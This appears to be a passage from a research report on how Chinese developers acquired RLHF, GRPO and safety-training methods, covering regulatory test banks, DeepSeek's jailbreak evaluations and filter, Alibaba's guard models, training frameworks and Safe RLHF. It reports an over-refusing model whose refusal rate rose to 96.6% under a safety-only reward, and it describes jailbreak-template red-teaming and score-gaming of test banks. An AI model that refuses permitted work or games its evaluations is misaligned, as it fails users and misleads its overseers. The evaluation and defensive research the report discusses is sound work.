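DeepSeek had V3, its model of December 2024, vote on the quality of answers to open-ended questions, and used the votes as feedback in training. It credited the approach to constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model judges answers against written principles. DeepSeek said that V3 improved markedly in subjective evaluations but gave no figure for how much the votes contributed. It also tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, an English test of picking the better of two answers. V3 scored 87.0%, or 89.6% when DeepSeek took the majority of six judgements. Both scores were close to those of the best American models of the time, but judging answers well doesn't guarantee that a model's votes will improve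 training.

Moonshot developed the idea further for Kimi K2. On its Kimi site, the company gives writing a research report as an example of a task with no checkable answer. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2 learned from such tasks. Moonshot first used open and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge answers. K2 then wrote several answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics described the general character Moonshot wanted, some guarded against tricks that raise the score without improving the answer, and annotators wrote others for particular prompts.

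When K2 judges its own writing, it might miss the same faults it missed as the writer. Moonshot therefore kept training K2's judgement on tasks with known answers while the main training went on. If K2 preferred a wrong solution to a right one, the mistake could be corrected, and Moonshot hoped that the better judgement would carry over to essays and advice. Using tasks with known answers in this way is probably the most original part of the method, since researchers at Meta had already trained a model on its own judgements in early 2024. In July 2025, users of the comparison site LMArena ranked K2 first among open models and fifth overall. Their votes reflect K2 as a whole, so they don't measure how much the rubrics helped.

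### Uptake abroad

Several Western developers have said they use GRPO. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, switched from PPO to GRPO for the last stage of training Tülu 3.1 in February 2025. Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus that April. In June the French company Mistral used it for Magistral, with several of the repairs described above. It took the higher upper limit from DAPO, dropped groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and stopped dividing by each question's own standard deviation. By November 2026, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) presented GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as a standard set of tools.

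The American start-up Arcee cites Moonshot's Kimi K2 in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). It also cites Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters that Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024 and Moonshot later used for K2. The K2 citation alone doesn't show which of Moonshot's ideas Arcee adopted, if any.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use GRPO. OpenAI already knew that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning when R1 came out, as it had released its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier.

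The developers abroad that openly adopted GRPO apparently learned it from papers and code, without hiring anyone from DeepSeek. Their experience helps test the argument about returnees. If papers and code were enough for Mistral, they were probably enough for many of the methods that reached China too. However, GRPO is an easy case because it has fewer components than PPO, and teams in China and Singapore had published many of the fixes for it by the time Mistral used it.

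There is much less evidence that Chinese safety methods have spread in the same way. GRPO can be used for safety training, since the reward determines what the model learns. Alibaba used it with a reward model that covered harmlessness, and Moonshot included safety in its rubrics. *BiasGRPO* (2026) uses GRPO to reduce social bias, arguing that it is more stable than PPO and, unlike DPO, lets the model learn from answers it generates during training. But in these cases only the algorithm or the judge is new, and the idea of what counts as safe comes from elsewhere. Peking University's Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm separately, is a better candidate for a Chinese invention in safety. No leading Western developer appears to have described building on it as Mistral built on GRPO and DAPO, although companies disclose so little about their safety training that some borrowing could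 easily have gone unreported.

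## Safety fine-tuning, red-teaming and the Chinese rules that require them

Any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must convince the government that its answers are acceptable. The training methods may have come from foreign papers, but Chinese regulators have decided much of what counts as a harmful answer, how many questions a company should test and how many answers may fail. Companies publish less about safety training than about the rest of post-training, so the rules are useful evidence of work that their technical reports leave out.

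### What the rules require

The main regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or university develops without offering them to the public. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

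The detailed tests come from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which oversees China's cybersecurity standards. Its October 2023 draft already listed 31 risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, and barred training on any source with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the draft as a supporting document that makes the Interim Measures more specific. TC260 published the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024.

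A national standard based on that document, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number is GB/T 45654-2025, and the T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. Companies can't easily ignore it, though, because one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process. Its reference method for testing a model needs three banks of questions:

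| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The first bank needs at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discrimination risks, and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can choose how to spread the remaining 870. It should update all three banks at least once a month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week.

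The standard also describes how a company can collect questions that make its model produce risky answers, use them to improve the model, and test it again. For example, if 150 of 1,000 sampled answers contain one of the risks, the model scores 85% and fails. Staff then write acceptable answers to similar questions, fine-tune the model on them and repeat the test. If 60 answers now fail, the model passes with 94%. This is red-teaming followed by safety fine-tuning, and a company could set it up from the standard without hiring anyone who had done it in California. However, a model can improve its score by learning the questions in the bank without becoming safer in general.

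A model can refuse at most 15 of the 300 sampled questions that it should answer. These include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every question containing a sensitive word would fail. The company has to teach its model to tell an ordinary question about Chinese history from one that regulators would want it to refuse. Keywords alone are poorly suited to this, which gives companies a practical reason to use safety fine-tuning.

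But the standard doesn't explain how to train a reward model or keep PPO stable. It mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as methods companies already know. It therefore explains why a company red-teams its model, and roughly how much, but not where its engineers learned to fix the problems they found.

Some of the knowledge probably moved between Chinese organisations while they were writing the standard. The drafting bodies include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but not Zhipu, Moonshot or ByteDance. A company could learn what to test by helping to draft the standard, though some of the people involved may have worked abroad, so this doesn't prove that the route was purely domestic. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard,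 thinks it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies are competing so fiercely.

### DeepSeek's tests and filter

Meinhardt and colleagues compared what the developers of four Chinese model families had published by December 2025. They noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2 report has a section on safety evaluations and that the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, published later in *Nature*, includes a 12-page safety report. For Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, they mentioned only detailed benchmark results.

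The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, compared with 26,000 in mathematics, and that DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, by outside researchers, had earlier said that R1 had not had extensive safety training. The *Nature* paper shows that R1 had some, but not whether it was enough.

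DeepSeek's own service also has a filter. Software checks each user's question against a list of keywords. If there is a match, the software sends the conversation to DeepSeek's V3 model with eleven written safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the service can then withdraw it. Most of the standards would be familiar to an American developer, since they cover weapons, hacking, hatred, privacy and self-harm. Others reflect Chinese conditions more directly, requiring that answers comply with local policies and not explain how to get around network restrictions or glorify "counter-mainstream culture".

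For its main in-house safety test, DeepSeek divided harms into 28 types, wrote 20 Chinese questions for each, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. It then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are instructions designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. GPT-4o judged the answers. For questions without jailbreak templates, its labels matched those of human reviewers more than 95% of the time in a sample that both checked.

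| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

DeepSeek rates R1's safety without its filter as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for plain questions, but R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair to R1, because the American results include any filters those companies run. Still, V3 was also tested without a filter and did much better than R1. DeepSeek also writes that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. That is true only with the filter, which cuts unsafe answers in this category from 28.9% to 6.6%.

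The R1 weights don't include the filter, so anyone who downloads them gets the model in the first row of the table. DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar filter.

The distinction also matters for the Chinese standard, which applies its 90% pass mark to a model's output before any other processing. On DeepSeek's plain questions, R1 alone would score about 75%, which suggests that a company could find it hard to meet the standard with the amount of safety training R1 received. This score doesn't mean that R1 failed an official assessment, because the official test uses different questions and judges, and R1 came out before the standard took effect.

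DeepSeek also translated its test into 50 languages. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 got 74.2% of the available points without the filter and 85.9% with it. The scoring is generous to cautious models, since one that refused every question would get 80%.

### Alibaba's guard models

Alibaba has published guard models, which label a question or an answer as safe or harmful, for anyone to download. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models in three sizes, which Alibaba made by fine-tuning Qwen3 on more than 1.19 million examples. One version classifies a complete text, while another checks each token as the chatbot produces it, so that a service can stop a harmful answer before it is finished.

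Alibaba used other models to make most of the training data. It gave them sample questions for each type of harm and had them write more, using a published method called Self-Instruct. It paired harmful questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Ordinary chat models rarely write harmful answers, so Alibaba generated these with a Qwen model that had not yet had post-training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference.

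Alibaba added a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". To find controversial text, it split its data in half and trained two models on one half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. This made one model more permissive than the other. Both models then labelled the other half, and Alibaba marked any text they disagreed on as controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process to label the rest.

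The new "controversial" label helped because American test sets differ on what counts as harmful. Alibaba measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guard model misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones. On OpenAI's moderation test, the largest Qwen guard model scored 81.3 when controversial texts counted as safe and 68.8 when they counted as unsafe. On Aegis, a test from the chipmaker Nvidia, it scored 76.0 when they counted as safe and 91.4 when they counted as unsafe. A Chinese company that copies Western safety data therefore has to choose among several Western policies.

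For Chinese, Alibaba used machine translation on four existing English test sets. Three came from Western researchers, and the fourth, BeaverTails, came from Peking University. Alibaba also built its own Chinese test of politically sensitive content, with 1,412 questions and 4,038 answers. These are the F1 scores for questions:

| Guard model | Translated WildGuardTest | Alibaba's political test |
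|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.2 | 48.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.3 | 19.8 |

WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama Guard from Meta, and PolyGuard from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute (*TRACE*, 2026). PolyGuard did nearly as well as Alibaba's model on the translated American questions and far worse on the political ones. Alibaba had an advantage on the political test because it wrote both the test and the training data. Foreign guard models also had no reason to follow Chinese policy, so Alibaba had to create its political protection at home, although it could import much of its protection against ordinary harms.

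The report defines politically sensitive content as deliberate and demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. This is much narrower than the standard, which also lists subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Alibaba hasn't described the political questions in enough detail to show which definition its labels follow in practice.

### One technique for different kinds of harm

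Alibaba also used its guard model as a judge in reinforcement learning. It took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, another American dataset. A small Qwen3 model wrote eight answers to each, and Alibaba dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. In the first attempt, the model being trained got a reward of 1 if the guard model rated both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. It learned to refuse almost everything. With its reasoning mode off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

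The second attempt used a separate score for helpfulness, h:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if unsafe} \\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If h is 3, a safe and helpful answer gets 3, a refusal gets −5 and an unsafe answer gets −10. The model therefore does best by writing something safe and useful, and refuses only when it can't. Refusals fell to 5.3%, while the share of answers that WildGuard judged safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%. A larger Qwen model judged more strictly and put the final share at 86.5%. Some other abilities declined. With reasoning on, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

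Like the other training formulas, this one doesn't define harm. If the guard model classifies criticism of a leader as unsafe, that criticism gets −10, the same score as instructions for making a bomb. A company can therefore learn the technique from research on dangerous requests and use it for censorship, or the other way round. Alibaba has since made the policy easier to change. *TRACE* reports that its newer guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, can apply categories the user defines and explain its judgements.

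### Where the categories came from

The lists of harms are harder to trace than the algorithms, because any sensible list will include violence and privacy. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) sets out the categories of Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, which follow a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The table compares them with the three Chinese lists.

| Harm | Chinese standard | DeepSeek's R1 test | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
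|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion and separatism | Listed separately | No category | Political category, defined as false information | No category |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Not named | Not named | Weapons in general, under violence | Separate category |
| Hacking | Not named | Under illegal behaviour | Under non-violent illegal acts | Under non-violent crimes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Not named | Under harmful behaviour | Separate category | Separate category |
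| Trade secrets and unfair competition | Listed separately | Under harmful behaviour | Not named | Not named |

The last row most strongly suggests borrowing. DeepSeek lists four economic harms: breaches of business ethics, infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets and unfair competition. The standard, which DeepSeek helped draft, lists the same four in a slightly different order. Other parts of DeepSeek's list, such as duties between spouses and the treatment of elderly relatives, have no close counterpart in the standard or Meta's categories, so DeepSeek may have written them itself.

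All six public test sets that DeepSeek used come from researchers outside China, including one that Anthropic collected from its own red-teaming. On HarmBench, an American test, R1 scored 35.0% without the filter and 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about copyright, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". The foreign test thus exposed a weakness on copyright, which the Chinese standard also covers.

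DeepSeek's published list has no political category, although the company must handle political content to serve the Chinese public. Its safety report therefore probably leaves out a large part of its testing, which makes its safety work look more Western than it is.

The opposite problem arises with weapons and cyberattacks. The standard's headings on terrorism, violence and danger to health may cover some of these cases, but it sets higher minimum numbers of questions for political content and discrimination. A company could do well on the official test with little protection against someone seeking help with a biological weapon. That protection depends more on foreign research, the company's own experts and any other pressure to do the work.

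### Other developers and voluntary commitments

Companies can easily borrow red-teaming methods. Moonshot, for example, tested K2 with attacks generated by Promptfoo, an open-source American tool that automates red-teaming. Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English from Tsinghua University. Such questions can test whether a model recognises a harmful act, but they are weaker evidence of how it will respond when someone asks for help with one. ByteDance's Doubao is a public chatbot in China, so the official tests apply to it regardless of how much the company publishes.

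More recently, some companies have addressed dangers that the standard hardly mentions. Alibaba's weapons and cyber safeguards for Qwen4-Max are one example. Zhipu's delay in releasing the GLM-5.4 weights may be another, but the delay doesn't show which dangers the company was testing for.

Several companies have also made voluntary promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories promised to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments that include red-teaming, issued by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with government backing. The best-known Chinese framework for frontier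 risks came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which published it with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

The commitments suggest that ideas about severe risks reached Chinese companies partly through diplomacy and industry bodies, neither of which requires anyone to change jobs. They are weak evidence of what companies do, since a company can promise to red-team without disclosing what it tested or found.

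## Shared software, datasets and Chinese-language teaching

A Chinese team that wants to train a model on human preferences no longer has to build as much as Zhipu did. It can download software that runs PPO, use comparisons that Anthropic paid annotators to make, and watch or read explanations in Chinese. It can do this without meeting anyone from a Western laboratory, though some of the people who wrote the explanations worked in one.

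### What the software does

PPO's four models, with 7 billion parameters each, need more memory than three of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips have. An RLHF framework is software that spreads the models over many chips, schedules when each one runs, and passes data between the models.

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides each round of PPO into three stages. The assistant writes answers, the other three models process them once, and the framework then trains the assistant and the value model.

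Writing answers and training on them use the chips differently. To write 256 tokens, the assistant runs 256 times and spends most of each run fetching parameters from memory, while training processes whole answers at once. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) reported that writing made up only about 20% of the computation in its setup but could take a large part of the time. With eight chips and a 7-billion-parameter model, training might be fastest with the model split into eight pieces, and writing fastest with it split in two and four copies running side by side. The framework then has to rearrange the parameters in every round. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, this means moving 140 gigabytes each time.

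The developer also has to decide which chips should hold the four models. If models share chips, they have to take turns running, and each has less memory. Putting them on separate chips lets them run at the same time, but some chips are then idle until others finish. In one example from Sheng and colleagues, the chips that hold the assistant and the value model are idle a third of the time.

| Framework | Who wrote it | Where the four models run |
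|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat (2023) | Microsoft | All on the same chips |
| OpenRLHF (2024) | An open-source team, with members at ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba | On separate chips, with an option to share |
| verl (2024) | ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong | Wherever the user chooses |

### From Microsoft's script to ByteDance's library

Yao and colleagues designed DeepSpeed-Chat to follow the InstructGPT paper's training method step by step, with a single script that runs the whole sequence. The software also offers two optional steps that the team says other reproductions often omitted: mixing pretraining text into PPO and averaging the model's parameters during training. A user could train a 1.3-billion-parameter model in 2.2 hours on one workstation chip, so a student could practise the whole procedure without access to a company's computers.

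Yao and colleagues report running PPO on a 30-billion-parameter model in 18 hours on one server with eight A100s. Zhipu said its 32-billion-parameter model needed at least eight such servers for two to three days, which is at least 20 times as much computing. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the task. Microsoft's benchmark used 256-token answers and made one pass through about 132,000 prompts, and in the examples the team describes fully, the reward model had only 350 million parameters. The benchmark shows that the software works, but a company that used it to budget for a commercial assistant would have greatly underestimated the computing required.

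Microsoft's team tried to reach Chinese developers. DeepSpeed (2023) published a Chinese announcement on 23 April, more than three months before the English paper, and promised "one-click" RLHF training in the headline. The team also has an account on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and a post on Tencent Cloud's developer site repeats the Chinese instructions. Alibaba published its first Qwen report five months after the announcement, so it could have used DeepSpeed-Chat, but the dates don't show that it did.

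The script was less convenient than the headline suggested. Hu, Wu and colleagues report in *OpenRLHF* (2024) that they had to fix bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat before its faster mode would work with Llama 2. They then compared it with their own framework on 32 A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. On a 70-billion-parameter model, DeepSpeed-Chat took 2.9 hours to process 1,024 prompts, and OpenRLHF took 75 minutes. Hu and colleagues were testing their own software, as Microsoft was when it reported large gains over earlier software, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

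OpenRLHF relies heavily on American work. It uses Microsoft's DeepSpeed for training, Ray to coordinate the models and vLLM to generate answers quickly. Ray and vLLM both came originally from the University of California, Berkeley. What matters more for the question of returnees is that the team turned several remedies for unstable training into features of the software. OpenRLHF can freeze the assistant while it trains the value model, and it can normalise the rewards. Alibaba had described both methods in its first Qwen report. OpenRLHF also starts the value model from the reward model's parameters and gives it a higher learning rate than the assistant's. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and in the published example the value model's is 18 times the assistant's.

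In 2022, a developer might have needed an experienced colleague to suggest these things, but by 2024 they could be found in a list of settings, with working values. Developers still had to use some judgement. Alibaba's report had left out the weight on pretraining text, and Hu and colleagues advise tuning it relative to the size of the main loss but don't give a number. A framework also trains on whatever reward it is given, so using one would not have shown Zhipu in advance that its assistant would forget its own name.

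ByteDance's verl is the open-source version of the system Sheng and colleagues describe. They separated the code that runs each model from the code that passes data between models, so a developer can change the training method without rewriting the rest. One of their examples is Peking University's Safe RLHF, which needs a fifth model to score harm. In older frameworks, adding a model could mean changing the program for every model that exchanged data with it.

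The project page for verl lists DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner as inspirations. Xibin Wu, an engineer at ByteDance, co-wrote both the OpenRLHF and HybridFlow papers, so experience could pass from one project to the other through him as well as through the code. He was already at ByteDance when he worked on OpenRLHF, so this link didn't depend on anyone returning from abroad.

The evidence of use is stronger for verl than for the other two frameworks. ByteDance used it to train Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and a preview model for the reinforcement learning behind Doubao-1.5-pro. Both cases mainly involve reasoning rather than safety or preferences. The page also lists Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, Baidu and Xiaomi among the organisations that have adopted or contributed to verl, alongside Amazon, LinkedIn and Microsoft Research. This list is weaker evidence because it doesn't separate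 users from contributors, and a company could appear on it after one research project. The fact that OpenRLHF's developers work at Chinese companies is weaker evidence still, since engineers often work on public software that their employers don't use.

By the time verl appeared, Alibaba and Zhipu had both published accounts of their first PPO systems, and Zhipu had found the public software too slow. Shared frameworks therefore can't explain how Zhipu first got preference training to work at scale. They matter more for companies that started later, and for how quickly new methods spread. Anyone can now run PPO, GRPO, RLOO or DAPO in verl by changing a few settings. Users can also learn from the documentation which versions of vLLM to avoid because of bugs that cause memory errors, the kind of advice people used to get from colleagues.

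Even this route involves some personal contact. The verl team has presented its work in Vancouver, Sunnyvale and San Jose. In January 2026, ByteDance's cloud business and Nvidia hosted a meeting for users in Shanghai. Engineers can learn the software without attending these events, but those who attend can ask questions that the documentation doesn't answer.

### Anthropic's comparisons

The helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic released in 2022 contains roughly 170,000 comparisons. Each comparison contains two versions of a conversation, usually differing only in the assistant's last answer, and marks the one the annotator preferred. A team can start preference training on this data without hiring annotators. Zhipu's own collection was not much larger, at about 222,000 comparisons.

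Hu and colleagues used the data in this way to test OpenRLHF. They mixed it with two other public collections to get about 200,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and ran PPO on a small Llama 2 model. They also trained a DPO version on the same comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to the SFT model 63.5% of the time and the DPO model to the SFT model 60.1% of the time. Hu and colleagues conclude that PPO did better than DPO. But they used only 160 prompts, and each result had a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. PPO's answers were also about 12% longer, which may have made GPT-4 favor them.

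Other Chinese groups have used the data for research and testing. Fudan University trained an English reward model on it for a 2023 study of PPO, and Alibaba used it to test the reward model for its first Qwen assistant. Anthropic also released transcripts in which people tried to get its models to give harmful answers, and DeepSeek used some of Anthropic's red-teaming data to test R1. Peking University took opening questions from the transcripts to build its BeaverTails safety dataset. Alibaba later translated BeaverTails into Chinese to test its guard models, so the test probably included questions that Anthropic's testers had originally written in English.

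No company in these cases said that it had trained a commercial assistant on Anthropic's comparisons. A company would have had good reasons to collect its own, because Anthropic's data is in English, the answers come from models that are now old, and the annotators were not applying Chinese rules on political content. The public data is most useful for building a first working system, or for checking that the software runs properly before paying for annotation.

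### Lessons in Chinese

Li Mu, then a scientist at Amazon in the United States, taught many Chinese viewers about these methods. In his videos, posted on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, he goes through a paper section by section. According to a copy of his list on ecosyste.ms, he posted a 67-minute video on InstructGPT on 29 December 2022, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. On 10 March 2023 he posted a 62-minute video on Anthropic's paper about training a helpful and harmless assistant. He had already covered ZeRO and Megatron, two systems that RLHF frameworks use to split large models across chips, in June 2022.

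Li presented InstructGPT as a practical technique. In his view, it showed how a team with a large model could use a modest amount of labelled data to make that model good enough for a particular purpose. This was useful advice for a company deciding whether to try the method.

The repository that lists his videos had 33,426 stars on GitHub in June 2026, according to SourcePulse's *paper-reading by mli*. Stars are bookmarks, and the repository also covers papers on images, proteins and speech. Many people probably knew about the series, but the star count doesn't measure how many watched the InstructGPT video, let alone how many went on to train a reward model at Alibaba or DeepSeek, and view counts would have the same problem.

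Yao Fu, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, wrote one of the more ambitious explanations. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) finished the English version on 11 December, while working at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They hoped it would serve as a roadmap for reproducing GPT-3.5. Fu and Guo Zhijiang of the University of Cambridge translated it into Chinese as *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* ("Tracing the origins of GPT-3.5's abilities"), which came out a week later.

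In the essay, Fu and colleagues work out how each OpenAI model was trained. The InstructGPT paper could not have covered this because OpenAI released several of the models later. They explain that text-davinci-002 had learned from human-written answers and from its own answers that annotators had selected, while its successor text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning. Readers could therefore compare the models to estimate roughly what each step had contributed. For example, text-davinci-002 was worse than its base model at learning from examples in a prompt, and text-davinci-003 recovered some of that ability. Fu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had mixed ordinary text prediction into the later training, the same remedy that Alibaba used in its first PPO system.

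Fu and colleagues also argue that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. OpenAI had reported using about 77,000 instructions, compared with 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's pretraining. Google had used only 0.4% as much computing to tune one of its models to follow instructions as to pretrain it. A company with a weak base model would conclude that it should improve its pretraining before spending heavily on RLHF. The InstructGPT paper explains the procedure but gives much less help with this kind of decision.

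Some of the essay is guesswork, because the team was studying OpenAI's models from outside. Fu and colleagues thought that training on computer code had probably taught the models to reason step by step, but warned that they had found only a correlation. Denny Zhou, a researcher at Google Brain, corrected their claim that an early model could not reason this way at all, and the Chinese edition says only that it did so very badly. Readers of the essay in China therefore benefited from his knowledge without having to know him.

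Chinese translations helped readers who wanted the original details. A personal blog's *[译][论文] InstructGPT* translates selected parts of the paper, with sections for the appendices on prompts and human data collection, which would be useful to a company hiring its own annotators. Renmin University's survey of large language models, first published in English in March 2023, also has a Chinese edition and covers RLHF among many other topics. The verl page links to a programming guide and several tutorials in Chinese.

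### Where the teachers learned

Li earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before working at Amazon. Fu studied at Peking University, then at Columbia and Edinburgh. Their explanations are public, but both men wrote them as members of the Western research community and could discuss the work with people close to it.

Other influential teachers trained in China. Zhao Xin, the lead author of the Renmin survey, earned his doctorate at Peking University. Su Jianlin, who studied at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou and later joined Moonshot, writes a widely read blog on the mathematics of language models. In 2021 he used it to introduce rotary position embedding, a way of encoding each token's position in a text. Meta later used the method in Llama, so Western developers also learned from his Chinese-language blog. These four teachers are too few and too well known to show what share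 of Chinese technical writing comes from people who have worked abroad.

A researcher abroad can teach thousands of people who never leave China this way, without returning home himself. That makes the effect of visa rules harder to predict. If the United States had refused Fu a visa in 2022, he might still have written the essay in Edinburgh, though perhaps with less help from American researchers.

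## University groups between research and company practice

Chinese universities used published training methods to produce labelled data, working code and tests that companies could use, along with people who had already run the training. Groups at Peking, Fudan and Tsinghua universities did some of the best-known work in 2023 and 2024. The best evidence that they influenced commercial models is a company's statement that it used a group's work to train or test a model, or a company paper co-written by members of the group.

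### Two judgements of every answer

Picking the better of two answers is hard when a user asks how to make methamphetamine, because the more detailed answer is both more helpful and more harmful. Two annotators could agree on how helpful and how harmful each answer is and still pick different ones.

In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University project, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first checked each question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm, child abuse and controversial political topics. The pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category, so a harmful question could still have a safe answer. The annotators then ranked several answers to the same question twice, once for each quality.

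The larger version of the dataset contains 99,734 different question-answer pairs, drawn from 16,851 questions. Its headline figure of 333,963 pairs counts each annotator's label separately. It also has 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings, helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62% on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful.

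Much of the material was American. The team took questions from Anthropic's transcripts and generated the answers with Alpaca, a small chat model that Stanford researchers had built on Llama. Peking University's main contribution was the labels, which came from more than 70 annotators with good English.

### How Safe RLHF works

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used labels of this kind to train two models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and should give harmful answers a positive score and harmless answers a negative one. For a pair of answers, its loss is

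$$-\log \sigma(c_1 - c_2) - \log \sigma(s_1 c_1) - \log \sigma(s_2 c_2)$$

Here c₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and c₂ is the cost of the less harmful one. Each s is +1 if annotators labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The first term is the ordinary comparison, and the other two push the cost above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones.

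Suppose the first answer is harmful with a cost of 1.5, and the second is harmless with a cost of −0.5. The loss is 0.80. If both costs rise by 1, the gap stays the same but the loss increases to 1.18, because the harmless answer now has a positive cost. A loss based only on comparisons would not have changed. This loss makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful, so the developer can set a limit on cost.

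Dai and colleagues then train the assistant to get the highest average reward it can while staying within that limit:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

R is the reward, C is the cost, and d sets how strict the limit is. With d at 0.5, for example, the average cost has to be −0.5 or lower.

The training enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily harm counts against reward. PPO trains the assistant on R − λC, with the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The software alternates between updating the assistant and λ, which rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, when it is under.

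Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked flat. A full guide to picking the lock has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while advice to call a locksmith has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.2, the guide scores 2.6 and the advice 1.7, so training favours the guide. If the assistant gives many answers like the guide, the average cost goes over the limit and λ rises. The advice scores higher once λ passes 0.5, and when λ reaches 1, the advice scores 2.5 and the guide 1. Once the assistant is safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

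The limit applies to the average cost, though. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but replaced that rule because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it. With d at 0, three answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 3. The method is therefore better suited to common, moderate harms than to rare, severe ones, such as help with a biological weapon.

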